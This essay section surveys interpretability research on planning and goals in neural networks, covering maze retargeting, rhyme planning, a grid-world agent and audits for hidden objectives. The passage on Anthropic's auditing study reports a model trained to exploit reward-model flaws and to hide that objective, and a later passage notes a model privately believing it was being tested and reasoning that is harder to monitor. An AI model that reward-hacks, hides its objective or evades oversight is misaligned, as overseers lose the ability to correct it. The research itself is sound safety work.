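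### Moving the target

The Sokoban interventions changed moves and routes. A more direct test of the network's objective would be to change what it treats as the target and check whether it plans a route to the new target.

Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues had done something similar in 2023 with a network that steers a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Editing these channels let them partly control where the mouse went, without moving the cheese or retraining the network.

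This network can be retargeted in a way that the linear attention layer can't. The edit changes only the destination, and the rest of the network steers the mouse there. But the edit gave only partial control, and the network also tended to head for the corner, so the cheese channels held only one of its targets. An observer who knew only about those channels would have predicted the wrong destination in some mazes.

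A strong chess network also appears to look a few moves ahead by itself, without the separate search program that engineers usually combine with such networks. Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in the network's internal workings in a 2024 study. So we can't conclude that no search happens inside AlphaGo's network just because it can play well without a search program.

### Planning in language models

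*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in advance, although it writes one token at a time and could have waited until the end of the line to pick a word that fit. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers changed this representation, the final word changed, and so did the words leading up to it.

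Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a definition of planning with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to write that word, and the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to read a future word from the model's activity is not enough, because a probe could also predict the next several outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without planning.

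The second condition excludes more cases. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is", and deleting that representation may prevent the model from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't help the model choose "is".

To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion weights wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when the answer required it.

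They then looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each tend to stand for one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 or 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features didn't help.

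Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, and the effect on "an" was much weaker than when the other features could change. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as one for writing "a" or "an". This counts against the explanation that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, with no planning involved. The models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences like "Now there is 1". Hanna and Ameisen cite this in response to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, since that explanation is much less plausible for these sentences.

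Even so, this kind of planning doesn't show that a model has a goal, because anticipating the noun also helps a model that only predicts text. The plan reaches only a word or two ahead and concerns nothing outside the sentence. Such planning is evidence of an ability that a system with goals might use to pursue them.

### Information that models hold but don't use

The evidence for longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified the rhyme early, but didn't choose the words in between to prepare for it. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They looked for representations of a family of rhymes, such as all words that end like "night". A plan to rhyme with "night" may be easier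 to detect than a plan to use one particular word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model holds information about the coming rhyme word and whether the model uses it there. They trained probes on the activity at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models of three families, the probes predicted the rhyme word much better there than at later positions. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

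To find out whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui replaced the activity at one position with activity from a prompt that had a different rhyme, such as a line ending in "fear" instead of "fright". If the model relied on that position, its second line should then rhyme with "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in every layer at once.

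| Model | Changed at the rhyme word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma relied on it there. The other two relied on the rhyme word. None of the 11 smaller models that Ma and Rui tested relied on the line break either. Ma and Rui suggest that information may collect at the line break simply because that position attends to the rhyme word, whether or not the model uses it later.

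Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B. Changing only what these heads copied from the rhyme word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. They also caution that inserted activity may have effects that a model's own activity wouldn't.

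Their test also doesn't check whether Gemma plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Moving information about a rhyme from one position to another changes which word ends the line, but a model could represent the rhyme at the line break and still select the final word only at the end of the line. Stronger evidence would require finding that changing the rhyme also changes the words in the middle of the line, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

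### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, reasoning before every move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it responded to the task and not to accidental details of the layout.

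When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door, so measuring only its success rate would have missed most of this behavior.

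The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70% of the squares from the model's activity before the model began to reason. It located the model and the goal to within about two squares on average, but was much less accurate about walls. A linear probe identified only 39% of the squares on 11-by-11 grids. A more flexible probe can compute more of the map itself instead of reading it from the model's activity, so the 70% figure is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

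If the model acts on an inaccurate map, some of its wrong moves should be correct on that map. On average, 58% of its wrong moves were correct on the reconstructed map. But there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right by chance. In mazes, where usually only one move is correct, the figure was 37%. The true grid also generally predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did.

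Another probe read the model's planned moves from its internal activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. If the probes were solving the mazes themselves, larger probes should have done better, but they didn't consistently do so. After reasoning, the next move was easier to read, but the map and longer plans were harder to read. One explanation is that a model that has written out its plan no longer needs to keep all of it in its internal activity.

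The evidence is weakest on whether the model uses what the probes found. The researchers recorded the model's activity on a grid with the goal or the model in a different place, then inserted it in place of the activity from which the probes had reconstructed the map. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time didn't change the model's moves. Replacing it in every layer at once did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses the map that the probes reconstructed. The Sokoban study went further, because its researchers could edit the plan itself and predict the resulting move.

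### A hidden objective that researchers put there

Claims about a trained network's goal usually can't be checked against a known answer. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to have a particular objective and asked other researchers to find it, so their answers could be checked.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human judges. The Anthropic researchers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 exploits had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that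 its objective, which they also trained it not to admit, was to do whatever reward models rate highly.

The evidence for this objective is how the model generalized. It exploited flaws that it had only read about and had never been trained to exploit, which a set of separately trained habits wouldn't explain. Nobody had found a search or a represented score inside the model.

Four teams that didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. Three identified it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, which contained the documents about the flaws. One commenter worried that a model could acquire a bad objective through reinforcement learning, which would leave no such documents to find.

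The fastest team succeeded after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which internal features became active. This seemed to reveal concealed information. But the Anthropic researchers later found that searching the training data for text similar to the prompt worked equally well and did not require looking inside the model.

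Features were more useful in another test. When the model added chocolate to an omelette, searching the training data for similar text found only other recipes. But the model's active features included some about flaws in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is much better evidence of a motive than the fast team's discovery, because it connects a particular internal state to an action.

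### How far researchers trust these tools

Newer tools can sometimes work without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In a test based on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

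The training rewards descriptions that let the second model reconstruct the activity accurately, and a false statement could help it do that. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Someone who read "the model wants a high score" in such a description would need to check that claim with other methods too.

Nobody has explained a current chatbot in nearly as much detail as the Sokoban network, and two leading teams no longer make such explanations their main aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, toward work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

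Part of the reason is that what models write is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but as of December 2026 its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
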